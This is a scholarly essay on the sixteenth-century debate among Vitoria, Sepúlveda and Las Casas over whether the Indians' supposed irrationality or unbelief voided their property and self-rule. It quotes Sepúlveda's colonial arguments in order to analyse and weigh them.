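# Vitoria, Las Casas and Sepúlveda on whether a people's supposed inferiority voids its property and self-rule

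## The dispute over the Indies and the meaning of dominium

During the first half of the sixteenth century Spain conquered much of the Caribbean, Mexico and Peru, and Spanish theologians and lawyers argued over whether it had any right to do so. Some writers held that the Indians could not own land or govern themselves because they were irrational, uncivilised or unbelievers, which would mean that the conquerors had taken nothing that belonged to anyone. Their opponents answered that the Indians had owned their goods and ruled their towns as lawfully as Christians did in Europe. Historians of the dispute mostly keep the participants' word "Indians" because the arguments concern a single class into which Spaniards had grouped many nations.

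Francisco de Vitoria (1486–1546), a Dominican friar, held the senior chair of theology at the University of Salamanca from 1526 until his death. In January 1539 he gave a *relectio*, a formal public lecture, on Spain's claim to rule the Indies. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda (1494–1573), a humanist scholar well versed in Aristotle, defended the conquest. Bartolomé de las Casas (d. 1566) went to the Caribbean as a colonist but later turned against the conquest. He became a Dominican and then bishop of Chiapas in southern Mexico, and he lobbied the Spanish court on the Indians' behalf for decades.

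Historians call Vitoria and his followers the School of Salamanca, a later and rather loose label. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *School of Salamanca* it covers nearly all the scholastic theologians of Spain and Portugal in this period, including some who were never at Salamanca, while a narrower usage covers only two or three generations of Vitoria's pupils. Domingo de Soto (1494–1560) and Melchor Cano (1509–1560) belong to it on any definition. Las Casas was their ally but not a Salamanca professor. Vitoria never debated Sepúlveda, since he died four years before the confrontation at Valladolid.

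### Private and public dominium

*Dominium* means rightful control. Latin writers used the word both for private dominium, which is ownership of goods and land, and for public dominium, which is political authority over a community. A king has authority over a farm without owning it, and Vitoria relied on this distinction in *The First Relectio* (the lecture of 1539 in its older English translation). Some lawyers called the emperor lord of the whole world, but Vitoria pointed out that even they meant lordship by jurisdiction, which would not entitle an emperor to turn provinces to his own use or give away towns and estates. The distinction also means that a people might keep its houses and fields and still lose its rulers.

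Dominium was also linked to *ius*, the Latin for "right". *Dominion Rights* (Mäkinen 2020) explains that *ius* had long meant "what is just", the correct state of affairs between people. From the twelfth century, canon lawyers (the lawyers of the Church) and theologians also used it for something a person has, a power to act or to claim. The German theologian Conrad Summenhart (c. 1450–1502), who passed this usage on to the Spaniards, gave as examples a father's right over his son, a king's over his subjects and a man's over his possessions. Vitoria adopted Summenhart's definition of a right as a power or faculty that belongs to someone according to the laws. He distinguished three senses of dominium: superiority, property, and the faculty of using a thing in accordance with the law. He thought that dominium in the last and broadest sense was the same as right.

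Soto used dominium more narrowly. He kept the word for a master's power over his slaves, or over things that he uses at will and for his own convenience, and so made it one kind of right among others. The difference affects how much a defender of the Indians has to prove. If dominium in its broad sense is the same as having a right, then anyone who can have rights can have dominium, and Vitoria argues directly from the first to the second in his lecture. On Soto's usage, a person might have some right without being master of anyone or anything.

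These definitions grew out of the teaching on confession. Theologians discussed dominium under the heading of restitution, the duty to give back what one has wrongly taken. Mäkinen explains that someone who had taken another's property could not receive absolution until he restored it. So a conqueror had a practical reason to care whether the Indians had been "true owners". If they had, on the face of it he owed them their land and gold back, and the king's conscience was at risk too.

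Vitoria asked whether, before the Spaniards arrived, the Indians had owned their possessions and whether there had been any true princes and overlords among them, one question for each kind of dominium. If the Indians had no dominium in 1492, their lands had no owner, and under the law of nations (*ius gentium*, the rules held to bind all peoples) ownerless things go to whoever first occupies them. If they did have it, Spain needed a title, meaning some legal or moral ground for claiming the land or the rule over it. Vitoria remarked that discovery by itself gave the Spaniards no more claim than the Indians would have had if they had discovered Spain. Showing that the Indians were true owners therefore removed one defence of the conquest but left several others, such as a just war, which he examined in the rest of the lecture.

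Vitoria also placed the burden of proof on those who denied that the Indians owned their goods. The Indians had been in peaceable possession of them, so everyone had to treat them as owners unless someone showed a reason not to. The only reasons he could think of were that they were sinners, unbelievers, or witless or irrational. Most of the later argument was about the charge of irrationality, but unbelief had the longer history in law.

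### Innocent IV and Hostiensis on unbelievers

Medieval lawyers had faced the problem in their dealings with Muslims, Jews and pagans. Sixteenth-century Spaniards kept citing two opinions, one by Innocent IV, pope from 1243 to 1254 and an accomplished canon lawyer, and the other by his pupil Henry of Segusio, usually called Hostiensis because he became cardinal bishop of Ostia. They reached opposite conclusions in their commentaries on the same papal letter.

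Innocent held that unbelievers can have possessions and jurisdiction lawfully and without sin. Muldoon (1980) quotes the Latin passage in *John Wyclif and the Rights of the Infidels*. Innocent argued that God made these things for every rational creature, not for believers alone, just as he makes the sun rise on the good and the bad. He concluded that neither the pope nor the faithful may take away unbelievers' goods, lordships or jurisdictions, a rule that protects both private and public dominium.

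But Innocent qualified this heavily. He thought the pope had authority in law over everyone, even where he could not exercise it in fact. The pope could punish pagans who broke the law of nature, the moral law known to all through reason, and could order unbelieving rulers to admit preachers and punish them if they refused. Innocent also defended the crusades to the Holy Land, partly because a Roman emperor had won it in a just war and the pope could reclaim it as heir to the empire. A sixteenth-century conqueror could therefore accept Innocent's view of property and still find grounds for war in the same few pages.

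Hostiensis wrote that when Christ came, all honour, rule, dominium and jurisdiction passed from unbelievers to the faithful. But he also held that nobody may force unbelievers to accept the faith, and that the Church should tolerate those who acknowledge its dominium over them. Innocent thus required an invader to point to something a people had done, whereas for Hostiensis their refusal to recognise the Church's lordship was enough.

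Hostiensis also made an argument about property, which Pagden (2015), in *Defending Empire*, traces to the belief that Roman law had made the emperors owners of the world. On this view, the popes, as the emperors' only true heirs, owned everything in it and could hand it out as they wished. Soto called this a recipe for tyranny. He said that even an absolute Christian king may use his subjects' goods only where the defence and government of the community require it.

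Hostiensis's followers admitted that rejecting Christ does not give cause for war against unbelievers. Vitoria found it absurd that the same people could be attacked and dispossessed for rejecting Christ's vicar. He added that no unbelievers acknowledge the pope's lordship, so punishing them for this means taking their property for unbelief itself, which no scholar on the other side would defend. He held that the pope has power over worldly affairs only so far as spiritual ends need it, and since the pope has no spiritual power over unbelievers, he has no worldly power over them either. This is a strong reply to the papal claim, but it does not address the two powers that Innocent had reserved, over breaches of natural law and over the admission of preachers. Both came back in the Spanish debates.

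Another doctrine based dominium on grace. The English theologian John Wyclif, following Richard FitzRalph, archbishop of Armagh, held that nobody in mortal sin has true dominium over anything. This would have denied property to most Christians as well as to pagans, and the Council of Constance condemned it in 1415. Vitoria still answered it, because it could be used against the Indians.

### From the papal grant to the New Laws

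Spain's official claim to the Indies began with a papal grant. When Columbus returned in 1493, the Castilian crown quickly obtained five bulls (formal papal decrees) from Alexander VI, granting it territorial rights over the lands it had discovered or was about to discover, so long as no Christian prince already held them. Other European rulers mostly gave the grant little weight, but the Spanish monarchy took it seriously. Pagden notes that the law code for the Indies still put the papal donation first among the king's titles in 1680.

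The first public attack came from within the colonies. On 21 December 1511 the Dominican friar Antonio de Montesinos told the Spaniards of Hispaniola, the island that Haiti and the Dominican Republic now share, that they were living in mortal sin because of their cruelty to the Indians. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Las Casas was among his listeners. King Ferdinand responded by calling advisers together at Burgos. The Laws of Burgos, which he issued in December 1512, regulated the Indians' work, food and religious instruction. They left in place the *encomienda*, the crown grant that entitled a colonist to the labour or tribute of an Indian community. The advisers also pronounced the royal title sound, and one of the arguments before them was Aristotle's doctrine that some people are slaves by nature. (The Encyclopedia puts this in 1513 and credits the verdict to Charles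 V, who did not inherit the throne until 1516.)

The *Requerimiento*, or "Requirement", followed in 1513. The royal jurist Juan López de Palacios Rubios drafted it for Spanish commanders to read out to Indians before attacking them. In it the crown called on the Indians to acknowledge the Church, the pope and the Spanish monarch, and threatened war if they did not. Vitoria described such a notice in 1539, without naming the document, and connected it with Hostiensis. Las Casas made the same connection, and most historians have followed him.

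Muldoon's evidence complicates the connection. In his treatise on the new lands, Palacios Rubios cited Innocent for the view that believers and unbelievers alike own things lawfully. He wrote that unbelief alone is no reason to make war on people or take their goods, and that Indians keep their property when they become Christians and Spanish subjects. But he would let the Church take away their rule, because he thought unbelievers deserved, by their unbelief, to lose power over those who converted. Innocent had been milder on that point, and would have allowed the pope to leave an unbelieving lord in power over converted subjects if the lord did not oppress them. So one of the crown's chief lawyers could sincerely grant the Indians private dominium while leaving their public dominium open to forfeiture, and a defence that proved only that they owned their land would not have answered his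 argument.

Pope Paul III declared in the bull *Sublimis Deus* of 2 June 1537 that the Indians were fully human and the rightful holders of their possessions. Vitoria gave his lecture eighteen months later. He justified raising the subject by citing reports of massacres, of innocent people plundered, and of princes driven from their rule. He also argued that because the Indians were not subject to Spain by human law, jurists alone could not settle the question, which fell under divine law and therefore to theologians like himself. Charles V, who had not asked for Vitoria's opinion, reacted harshly, but his New Laws of 1542 forbade the enslavement of Indians and the grant of new encomiendas, which infuriated the colonists.

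### The meetings at Valladolid, 1550–1551

In April 1550 Charles V halted further conquests and summoned a *junta*, an assembly of advisers, to Valladolid in northern Castile. More than a dozen theologians, officials and administrators, including Soto and Cano, sat as judges in the college of San Gregorio. History Today's *The Valladolid Debate on the Rights of Indigenous People* gives the opening day as 15 August. Sepúlveda spoke first, for three hours, and Las Casas then spoke for five full days.

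Las Casas and Sepúlveda agreed that the Indians should become Christians. They disagreed over whether Spain could lawfully make war on them and subject them to its rule before preaching to them, in order to make conversion easier. This question was narrower than Vitoria's in 1539. The two men argued about ownership, self-rule and reason to support their conclusions about war, but nobody asked the judges to rule on whether the Indians were true owners. The judges never announced a common verdict.

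The first session ran through August and September 1550 and the second through April and May 1551. Most of what survives comes from a small volume that Las Casas had printed at Seville in September 1552. Glanville, Lupher and Feile Tomes (2023), in *Contained Herein Is a Debate or Disputation*, have translated the whole of it into English for the first time. It holds four texts:

- an unsigned statement of the subject, which the translators attribute to Las Casas and date to 1551;
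- Soto's summary of both speeches, from the autumn of 1550, which he undertook mainly in order to cut Las Casas's down to size;
- Sepúlveda's answers to twelve objections that he found in Soto's summary;
- Las Casas's twelve Replies to those answers, most of them far longer than what they reply to.

The third text is usually called the Objections, although it contains Sepúlveda's answers to objections that Las Casas had made. Sepúlveda was absent for the five days when Las Casas spoke, so he was answering Soto's abridgement. The two men engaged each other much more directly on paper than in the hall. Las Casas wrote the Replies between the sessions, and Sepúlveda learned of them only when he returned to Valladolid in April 1551. He asked to address the judges again. His outline for that speech also survives and deals mostly with the bull of Alexander VI, which he accused Las Casas of misusing.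 He later said that the judges heard him.

Las Casas chose what went into the Seville volume and gave himself the last word in it. Sepúlveda responded by denouncing the book to the Inquisition in 1553–54. Both men stated their cases more fully in other works. Sepúlveda had printed a Latin *Apologia* at Rome in 1550, a summary of his longer dialogue on the just causes of war. Las Casas also wrote a Latin *Apologia*, known in English as *In Defense of the Indians*. Lehigh University's *New Spain* dates the first draft of Las Casas's *Apologia* to around 1548–1550 and identifies it with the text he presented at Valladolid, whereas Glanville and colleagues date the surviving work to after the debate. Las Casas told the judges that he had read them only part of his *Apología*, so the Latin book is better evidence of his views than of what the judges heard.

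## Sepúlveda's case that less rational peoples should be ruled by others

Sepúlveda's main argument for conquest was that some peoples have so little prudence and virtue that better peoples ought to govern them, and may subdue them by force if they refuse. He took this argument from Aristotle, and he was not the first to apply it to the Indians. It does not rely on the papal grant or on the Indians' unbelief.

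### Aristotle's slave by nature

In the first book of the *Politics*, Aristotle discusses slavery as part of running a household. A household needs tools, and he calls the slave a living tool that the master uses in daily life. As Mas Torres (2019) explains in *Elementos clásicos en el pensamiento político de Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda*, a tool exists for the sake of its user, so a natural slave is a human being who belongs to someone else and not to himself.

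Aristotle then said that such people do exist. In his view, they differ from others as the body differs from the soul, and their best work is physical. They can recognise reason in someone else but do not have it themselves. Obedience is therefore good for them, though he thought that a master rules mainly for his own benefit. He distinguished this kind of slavery from legal slavery, the bondage of people captured in war. He noted that some wars are unjust, and that nobody would say that a man who does not deserve slavery is a slave.

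Two other remarks in the *Politics* made the doctrine useful to conquerors. Aristotle quoted the poets' saying that Greeks should rule barbarians and explained it by claiming that barbarians and slaves are the same by nature. This extended a theory about individuals to whole peoples. He also treated war as a kind of hunting that men may properly use against people born to obey but unwilling to.

W. L. Newman, the Victorian editor quoted in Fernández-Santamaria's *Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda on the Nature of the American Indians* (1975), pointed out that Aristotle's doctrine of natural slavery allows the slave some moral virtue without explaining how a person who cannot deliberate could have any. Vitoria avoided the doctrine's worst consequences by denying that Aristotle meant to strip the less intelligent of their property.

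### Mair and the advisers at Burgos

The Scottish theologian John Mair (c. 1467–1550), who taught at Paris, applied the doctrine to the Indians in 1510. He did so while discussing Christian rule over unbelievers in a commentary on Peter Lombard's *Sentences*, the standard theology textbook. Mair did not think that unbelief alone took dominium away. He argued instead that the people of the newly found islands lived like beasts, and that experience had confirmed what Ptolemy said about wild men in extreme climates. He concluded that they were slaves by nature and that the first person to conquer them ruled them justly. He cited the *Politics* in support, including the saying about Greeks and barbarians.

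Mair had never seen the Indies and gave the matter only a few lines. But his argument threatened both private and public dominium, because a natural slave in Aristotle's strict sense belongs to another person and so can hardly own a field or govern a town.

King Ferdinand's advisers heard the same argument at Burgos in 1512. Las Casas later recorded two of their opinions in his *History of the Indies*. A lawyer named Gregorio wanted to put the Indians under a master's rule because, he said, they were reported to have no more judgement than talking animals. Bernardo de Mesa, a Dominican and royal preacher, admitted that they were not slaves in law, since nobody had bought them or captured them in a just war. But he thought they lacked the understanding and perseverance to keep the faith, and that some form of servitude would do them good.

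Matías de Paz, a Dominican theologian who also advised the king, took a different view, which Valencia Constantino (2020) sets out in *La “defensa” aristotélica de la esclavitud de los indios americanos*. Paz distinguished despotic rule, which a master has over slaves, from royal rule, under which people obey a lord but remain free because he governs for their benefit more than his own. He held that the king, with the pope's authority, could have royal rule over the Indians but could not rule despotically over those who accepted baptism. He also held that anyone who had kept converts in despotic servitude owed them restitution. Paz still allowed the king to demand services from converts, perhaps heavier ones than Christians owed in Spain, to repay the cost and labour of the voyages. Sepúlveda later used the same distinction to defend himself.

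### *Democrates secundus* and the *Apologia*

Sepúlveda, the emperor's official chronicler and a former teacher of Prince Philip, wrote *Democrates secundus* ("the second Democrates") around 1544, while working on the Latin translation of Aristotle's *Politics* that he published in 1548. He never went to the Americas. The book is a dialogue in which Leopold, a German with some Lutheran leanings, raises doubts and Democrates answers them on Sepúlveda's behalf. A conversation with Cortés at the prince's palace has left Leopold wondering how Spaniards could justly make war on people who had done them no harm. Columbia College's *The New World* has long extracts in English.

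The universities of Salamanca and Alcalá reported against the book, and Sepúlveda never got a licence to print it. He defended it in the shorter *Apologia pro libro de iustis belli causis*, which ends with the text of Alexander VI's bull. Glanville, Lupher and Feile Tomes (2023), in *The Defence of the Book, On the Just Reasons for War*, explain that he answered seven objections there and hoped scholastic reasoning would please the theologians better than his literary style had.

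In the dialogue, Democrates first sets out which authorities count. He says that divine law permits anything natural law permits. He reads Christ's command to turn the other cheek as advice for those who seek an apostle's perfection, and says it does not cancel the right of self-defence. On natural law, he holds, the best guides are the philosophers, above all Aristotle, whose teaching has become the common opinion of the wise. Vitoria had claimed the question of the Indies for theologians, but Sepúlveda's position in effect let anyone who knew Aristotle well decide it. Mas Torres notes that the Dominicans distrusted this because they thought a humanist, as a man of letters, had no business deciding such matters.

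Democrates then lists the usual just causes of war: repelling force, recovering stolen goods, and punishing wrongdoers whom their own cities have failed to punish. He adds a further cause, less common but in his view just as well founded, and he goes on to give four grounds for war against the Indians:

1. Their natural condition is such that they ought to obey others, and they refuse.
2. They eat human flesh and worship demons, and war would put an end to these crimes.
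3. They sacrifice innocent people every year, and war would rescue the victims.
4. War would open the way for preachers and make their work easier.

Leopold objects that Christians also steal, murder and commit adultery, so if crimes against nature justified war, any nation could attack any other. Democrates replies that one must judge a nation by its public customs and institutions. Spanish thieves break Spanish law, but he believes the Indians have no laws or moral standards against the practices he condemns. He concedes that war would seem unlawful against a civilised and humane people in the New World who worshipped the true God by the light of nature, even if they had never heard of Christ. Sepúlveda's case, unlike Hostiensis's, therefore depends on what the Indians were actually like.

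Democrates agrees with Augustine that nobody can force another person to believe. But he thinks Christians may make pagans listen to preaching, and that in an age with few preachers and fewer miracles this requires conquering them first. Mas Torres points to a harsher passage, in which Democrates argues that the Indians fear their own priests and princes and that only fear of the Christians will drive out that fear. Leopold objects that this is doing evil so that good may come, and Democrates answers that a lesser evil can take the place of a good.

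### The rule of the more perfect over the less perfect

Sepúlveda's first ground rests on a single axiom, which he regarded as the basis of natural law, that perfection should rule over imperfection, strength over weakness, and outstanding virtue over vice. In *De la justa causa de la guerra contra los indios*, the Spanish version of the dialogue, he says that natural law requires matter to obey form, the body to obey the soul, appetite to obey reason, animals to obey man, wives to obey their husbands, and children to obey their fathers.

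Sepúlveda applied the axiom first to individuals. He argued that perfection in a person means prudence and talent, so people who excel in these are natural masters even if they are physically weak, while the slow-witted are natural slaves however strong they are. He held that nations differ in the same way, according to how far they live by reason and natural law. By this test he judged the Spaniards superior to the Indians and concluded that the Indians ought to obey them. If they refused and no other way was open, he thought the Spaniards could compel them by war, as Aristotle allowed in the passage on hunting. He also cited the Book of Proverbs, where the fool is to serve the wise.

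This argument is stronger than Mair's because it does not require the Indians to be without reason. Democrates says that they are not bears or monkeys. He needs only a large enough difference in how much reason they have, so proving that the Indians had some reason would not be enough to refute him.

Sepúlveda held that the right kind of rule depends on the people ruled. Upright and intelligent people should live under civil rule, or under a king who governs as a father does. For barbarians he prescribed *herile* rule, the rule of a master (*herus*) over his household. Mas Torres notes that in a later work on kingship Sepúlveda placed most people between the two extremes, as neither lords nor slaves by nature.

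Leopold objects that, according to the jurists, all men were born free and slavery was introduced contrary to nature. Democrates answers that jurists use "slavery" to mean a condition imposed by superior force, the law of nations or civil law, while philosophers use it to mean inborn slowness of mind together with inhuman and barbarous customs. Democrates can therefore call the Indians slaves by nature while agreeing that no law has enslaved them.

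The principle that the wiser should rule also raises a problem for Europe's own kings. Leopold supposes that the throne of Tunis passes to a prince less wise and virtuous than his younger brothers, and asks whether it should go to the best of them instead. Democrates concedes that, strictly, the wisest should always rule. But he argues that a people may put up with a poor king to avoid a greater upheaval, just as a doctor will leave bad humours alone if purging them might kill the patient. On this view, a foolish king in Europe keeps his throne only because removing him would do more harm than good. A critic could apply the same test to Mexico, where the upheaval had already happened and had been enormous.

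Leopold also asks why the French or the Italians should not have the same right over the Indians as Spain. Democrates says that the best claim belongs to the most prudent, just and religious nation, and that very few can compare with Spain. Mas Torres finds this a poor answer. A right based on superiority belongs to everyone who is superior, so to reserve it for Spain, Sepúlveda must also rank the nations of Europe.

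### Sepúlveda's evidence and its sources

Democrates says that the Indians are as inferior to the Spaniards as children are to adults or women to men. He even compares the difference to that between cruel and merciful peoples, and almost to that between apes and men. But Aristotle does not class children or women as slaves, and children grow up. The comparisons imply different kinds of rule with different purposes, and Sepúlveda left it unclear which kind he meant to apply to the Indians.

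For the Spanish side, Sepúlveda cites the writers and scholars Lucan, the two Senecas, Isidore of Seville and King Alfonso the astronomer, as well as the Muslims Averroes and Avempace. He also praises Spanish frugality and the mercy of Spanish soldiers to the defeated. Castilla Urbano, in *El Democrates secundus de Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, ¿retórica o ideología?*, connects this with the civic humanism Sepúlveda absorbed in Italy, in which a people was judged by Roman virtue, letters, military glory and patriotism.

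Sepúlveda contrasts the Spaniards with the Indigenous peoples of the Americas, whom he calls "half-men" (*homunculi*) with barely a trace of humanity. He says they have no learning, no writing and no written laws, and only a vague memory of their past, kept in paintings. He claims that they eat human flesh and fight each other ferociously, yet that thousands of them have run away from fewer than a hundred Spaniards. He grants that some are skilled craftsmen but doesn't count this as evidence of reason, because birds and spiders also make things skillfully.

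Mexico was the difficult case, since its people had well-planned cities, trade and elected kings. Democrates argues that houses and commerce show only that they are not wholly without reason, because natural need leads people to such things. He says that nobody in Mexico owns a house or field that he can leave to his heirs, since everything belongs to lords who are wrongly called kings. In his account, the people farm land for the king and for public feasts and sacrifices, and keep only a third for themselves. He concludes that they were born to slavery, because they put up with this willingly and never used a king's death to win a freer government, although the monarchy was elective.

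Sepúlveda's argument is very hard to test because he takes the Indians' obedience to their own rulers as proof of a servile nature, and their resistance to Spanish rule as a cause for war. Europeans also lived for generations under kings who taxed them heavily. Even if he had been right about Mexican property and taxes, he would have shown that Mexico's government was oppressive, not that its people lacked the ability to reason.

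One of Sepúlveda's main sources on the Indies was Gonzalo Fernández de Oviedo (1478–1557), whose *General and Natural History of the Indies* began to appear in 1535. Oviedo had served the crown for years in Panama and Hispaniola and had the first-hand experience Sepúlveda lacked. But he had not lived in Mexico, so Sepúlveda had to rely on other reports about the Mexicans, whom he called the most civilised of all the Indians. Las Casas attacked Oviedo bitterly and devoted a chapter of his Latin *Apologia* to Oviedo's motives for defaming the Indians. Much of Sepúlveda's first ground depends on how reliable a few Spanish informants were, several of whom had taken part in the conquest or profited from it.

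### What the Indians would gain, and what they would lose

Sepúlveda insisted that Spanish rule would benefit the Indians greatly. They would exchange cruel and impious masters for Christian ones, under a servitude "a little less harsh", and would receive good laws and the true faith. At the end of the dialogue Democrates asks for a just, mild and humane government over the Indians the Spaniards had pacified. It would serve their welfare as well as the rulers' advantage and give them the liberty that suits their condition. Fernández-Santamaria describes this as a mixture of a father's rule and a master's. As the Indians became more civilised and Christian, the Spaniards were to give them more freedom.

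Sepúlveda's argument departs from Aristotle, whose master rules chiefly for his own benefit. It is closer to guardianship, in which someone manages another person's affairs for that person's good. Guardianship normally ends when the ward grows up, but Sepúlveda set no such end. He held that even Indians who willingly accepted the faith and the Spanish king should not have the same rights as the king's other Christian subjects, because he thought it unjust to give equal rights to unequal people.

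The Indians lose most in public dominium. Sepúlveda does not regard their lords as true kings, and if natural law requires the people to obey the Spaniards, no native ruler can lawfully keep Spain out. Mas Torres concludes that Sepúlveda's real aim in using Aristotle was to deny that the Indians were political subjects, people with standing to decide how they should live together. Sepúlveda's model was the Roman empire, and he often called the Indians clients or tributaries, the words for peoples who kept a local life of their own under Rome's authority.

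Sepúlveda's Democrates dismisses as childish the idea that the Indians lost their goods and liberty simply because they were slaves by nature. Civilised nations also contain people who are natural slaves by the philosophers' standard, and these people remain free in civil law. Indians who submitted peacefully would therefore keep their goods and pay tribute. Those who resisted fell under the ordinary law of war, which allowed the victors to take the goods of the defeated. Mas Torres also finds in the dialogue the argument that Spaniards may take the Indians' goods because the Indians use them for a way of life that divine law condemns.

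For Sepúlveda, a people's inferiority could void their ownership only indirectly. It gave the Spaniards a right to rule the Indians. If the Indians resisted, war against them was just, and in a just war they could lose their property as well as their independence.

Leopold thinks the Spaniards owe back what they took, just as robbers do, because they went to war for gold and fought with great cruelty. Democrates answers that a person can approve of a prince's rule without approving his officers' sins, and that some reports on the conquest of Mexico cast doubt on whether everyone fought cruelly. He does not deny that individuals committed crimes, only that those crimes make the cause unjust.

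### How the wording changed

Sepúlveda stated his position in a sentence of the *Apologia* that Valencia Constantino quotes in Latin. He wrote that the barbarians should not lose their possessions or be enslaved, but should come under Christian rule to stop them from obstructing preachers and blaspheming God through idolatry. He does not mention natural inferiority in that sentence.

Sepúlveda kept the first ground but stated it more cautiously. Citing Thomas Aquinas, he now defined barbarians as people lacking in reason, who must obey those who are more civilised and prudent in order to acquire better customs and institutions. Aquinas carried more weight than Aristotle with the theologians Sepúlveda needed to persuade. In Soto's summary of the speeches at Valladolid a few months later, Sepúlveda begins with the Indians' idolatry and other sins and moves their natural rudeness to second place.

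In a letter to Francisco de Argote, written before 1552, Sepúlveda said he wanted "regal and civil rule" over the Indians for their benefit, not herile rule (the rule of a master). That is hard to reconcile with *Democrates secundus*, where he had prescribed herile rule for barbarians. Glanville, Lupher and Feile Tomes (2023), in the *Introduction* to their translations, trace such changes across four texts and attribute them to pressure from Las Casas and the Dominican theologians. Valencia Constantino accepts that Sepúlveda may have wanted to calm his critics, but thinks he had favoured political rule all along. The closing pages of the dialogue, which describe a mild and humane government, give that view some support.

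### Slaves, serfs or subjects

Modern scholars disagree about what Sepúlveda meant by calling the Indians *natura servi*. Lewis Hanke, whose *Aristotle and the American Indians* (1959) did much to shape the subject in English, held that he meant slaves. Columbia College's introduction likewise describes Valladolid as a debate over a right to enslave the Indians. The phrase comes from Aristotle, who was certainly writing about slaves. Las Casas also read it that way, and Fernández-Santamaria suggests that Hanke may simply have adopted Las Casas's reading. But Hanke also notes in *Aristóteles e os índios americanos*, the Portuguese version of the book, that Sepúlveda vehemently condemned wars whose only purpose was to take captives. This is evidence against a general licence to enslave.

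Robert Quirk argued in 1954 that Sepúlveda's *servus* should be translated as "serf". Classical Latin has only *servus* for both slave and serf, and Sepúlveda would not use un-Ciceronian words. Spanish distinguished the *siervo* from the *esclavo*. In Spain a slave was in bondage because of something that had happened to him, such as capture, whereas a serf held his low position because of what he was. Natural servitude was thus closer to serfdom. This reading makes good sense of the contrast between what jurists and philosophers meant by servitude. But a serf still owes labour to a lord, which is fairly close to what the colonists wanted from the encomienda.

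Valencia Constantino goes further and argues that Sepúlveda meant only political subjection. He points to Sepúlveda's Latin translation of the *Politics*, which renders Aristotle's verb for ruling over slaves as *imperare* and describes natural slaves as people best governed by *imperium*, the Roman word for public command. He thinks Sepúlveda was deliberately replacing a master's ownership with a king's authority. He adds that the Laws of Burgos had already made the Indians free subjects of the crown, so their legal status was settled.

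Neither point is decisive. *Imperium* could also mean a master's power, and Sepúlveda wrote of *herile imperium*. The Burgos laws did not end the enslavement of Indians captured in war, which the crown permitted for much of the period before the New Laws.

The evidence best supports a position between Quirk's and Valencia Constantino's. Sepúlveda wanted the Indians to be a subject people, legally unequal to Spaniards and under an authority that was partly a master's, but he did not think their nature made them anyone's private property. Indians captured in a war to impose that authority could still be legally enslaved, as war captives ordinarily could. In all these readings the Indians lose their self-government, but the readings differ over what liberty they would keep as individuals.

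## Vitoria's case that whoever can be wronged can own

Vitoria knew the argument from natural slavery long before Sepúlveda wrote his dialogue. He was a student in Paris in 1510, when Mair applied it to the Indians. In his lecture of 1539 he made it the opening objection to the Indians' ownership. The version he stated there was harsher than Sepúlveda's, because it would have deprived the Indians of their goods and even their persons, as well as their self-rule. His reply is in the first part of the lecture, which fills twenty-four numbered paragraphs in *On the Indians Lately Discovered*, J. P. Bate's English translation.

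### The objection from slavery

The objection combines Roman law with Aristotle. Roman law held that a slave can own nothing and that whatever he acquires belongs to his master. Aristotle held that people with too little reason to govern themselves are slaves by nature. Vitoria's imagined opponent adds that if such people exist anywhere, they exist in the Indies, where the inhabitants seem little different from animals. On this argument, the Indians had never owned anything.

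Even if the Indians had no masters before the Spaniards came, an opponent could still argue that they were slaves. Under the Digest, the collection of legal opinions that the emperor Justinian issued in 533, a slave may have no master, and anyone may take a slave whose master has abandoned him. On this reasoning the Spaniards could have claimed the Indians themselves as ownerless goods.

Vitoria answered this by pointing to the Indians' peaceful possession of their goods, which made them owners until someone showed otherwise. Most of the first part of the lecture is about who is capable of owning, but a people capable of owning land might still own none. Peaceful possession takes Vitoria from the claim that the Indians could own to the claim that they did.

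He had prepared the ground with some remarks on acting in doubt. Someone who acts in a doubtful matter without consulting competent advisers sins, he said, even if the act turns out to be lawful. Nor can he plead invincible ignorance, an error he could not have avoided, because he did not do what he could to find out. Someone who does ask, and follows the advice, acts safely even if the advisers are mistaken. Vitoria thought the conquest was a doubtful matter of this kind, and he said he was not sure that anyone had ever called on theologians fit to judge it. (Ferdinand had in fact consulted Dominicans at Burgos, Matías de Paz among them.)

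### Mortal sin

Vitoria then took up the three possible reasons for denying that the Indians were owners, beginning with sin. In the 1350s, during a quarrel with the friars about poverty, FitzRalph had developed the doctrine that dominium depends on grace. Wyclif used it in the 1370s to argue that lay rulers could take property from a sinful clergy. Vitoria also blamed the doctrine on the Waldensians, a lay movement that began in twelfth-century Lyon.

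Vitoria set out FitzRalph's reasoning. All dominium comes from God, because God made everything. A human king does not give towns and strongholds to rebels, and he takes back any he has already given them, so God would not leave dominium with those who disobey him. The Bible seemed to confirm this, since God deposed Saul and drove Adam out of paradise. FitzRalph also argued from Genesis 1, where God makes man in his own image to have dominion over the other creatures. If dominium rests on that image, and a sinner no longer shows it, then a sinner has no dominium.

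Vitoria noticed that both men seemed to be thinking mainly of rulers, but he said their reasoning also covered property. Anyone who accepted it could argue that because the Indians had always lived in mortal sin, they had never owned or governed anything.

The Council of Constance had already condemned Wyclif's view, but Vitoria also argued against it. He accepted FitzRalph's premise that dominium rests on God's image in man, but denied his conclusion that sinners lose it. *Human Dignity in the Thought of Vitoria*, an article in the Dominican journal *Blackfriars*, quotes his answer that man is God's image "by nature, that is by his reasoning powers". A thief or an idolater can still reason, so he keeps both the image and his dominium.

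Vitoria had given a more everyday example in his commentary on Aquinas's discussion of restitution. Langella (2016), in *Il dominium in Francisco de Vitoria*, dates the commentary to the academic year 1535–36. Vitoria said that a prostitute need not return her fee, because the client owned the money and gave it willingly, so it became hers despite the sin. Tellkamp (2009), in *Ius est idem quod dominium*, shows that Summenhart had held much the same. For Summenhart, civil dominium does not depend on charity, the love of God that mortal sin destroys, and an unjust man can still be a just owner.

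Tellkamp takes from this a distinction between having dominium and using it well, and argues that Vitoria relied on it in defending the Indians. The distinction also counters Sepúlveda's argument from the Indians' sinful use of their goods, because using a thing badly may be a sin but does not make it someone else's.

### Unbelief and the case of heretics

Vitoria followed Aquinas on unbelief. Aquinas taught that human law introduced lordship and that the coming of the faith did not abolish it. A pagan therefore keeps whatever natural and human law have given him.

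Heretics were a harder case, and Vitoria gave them eleven of his twenty-four paragraphs. They had received the faith and rejected it, and Church law punished them by confiscating their property. Vitoria accepted that a heretic is liable to confiscation from the day of his offence. If a court condemns him, even after his death, its judgment cancels every sale and gift he has made since the offence. But the treasury may not seize anything until a court condemns him, because natural and divine law forbid carrying out a penalty before the verdict.

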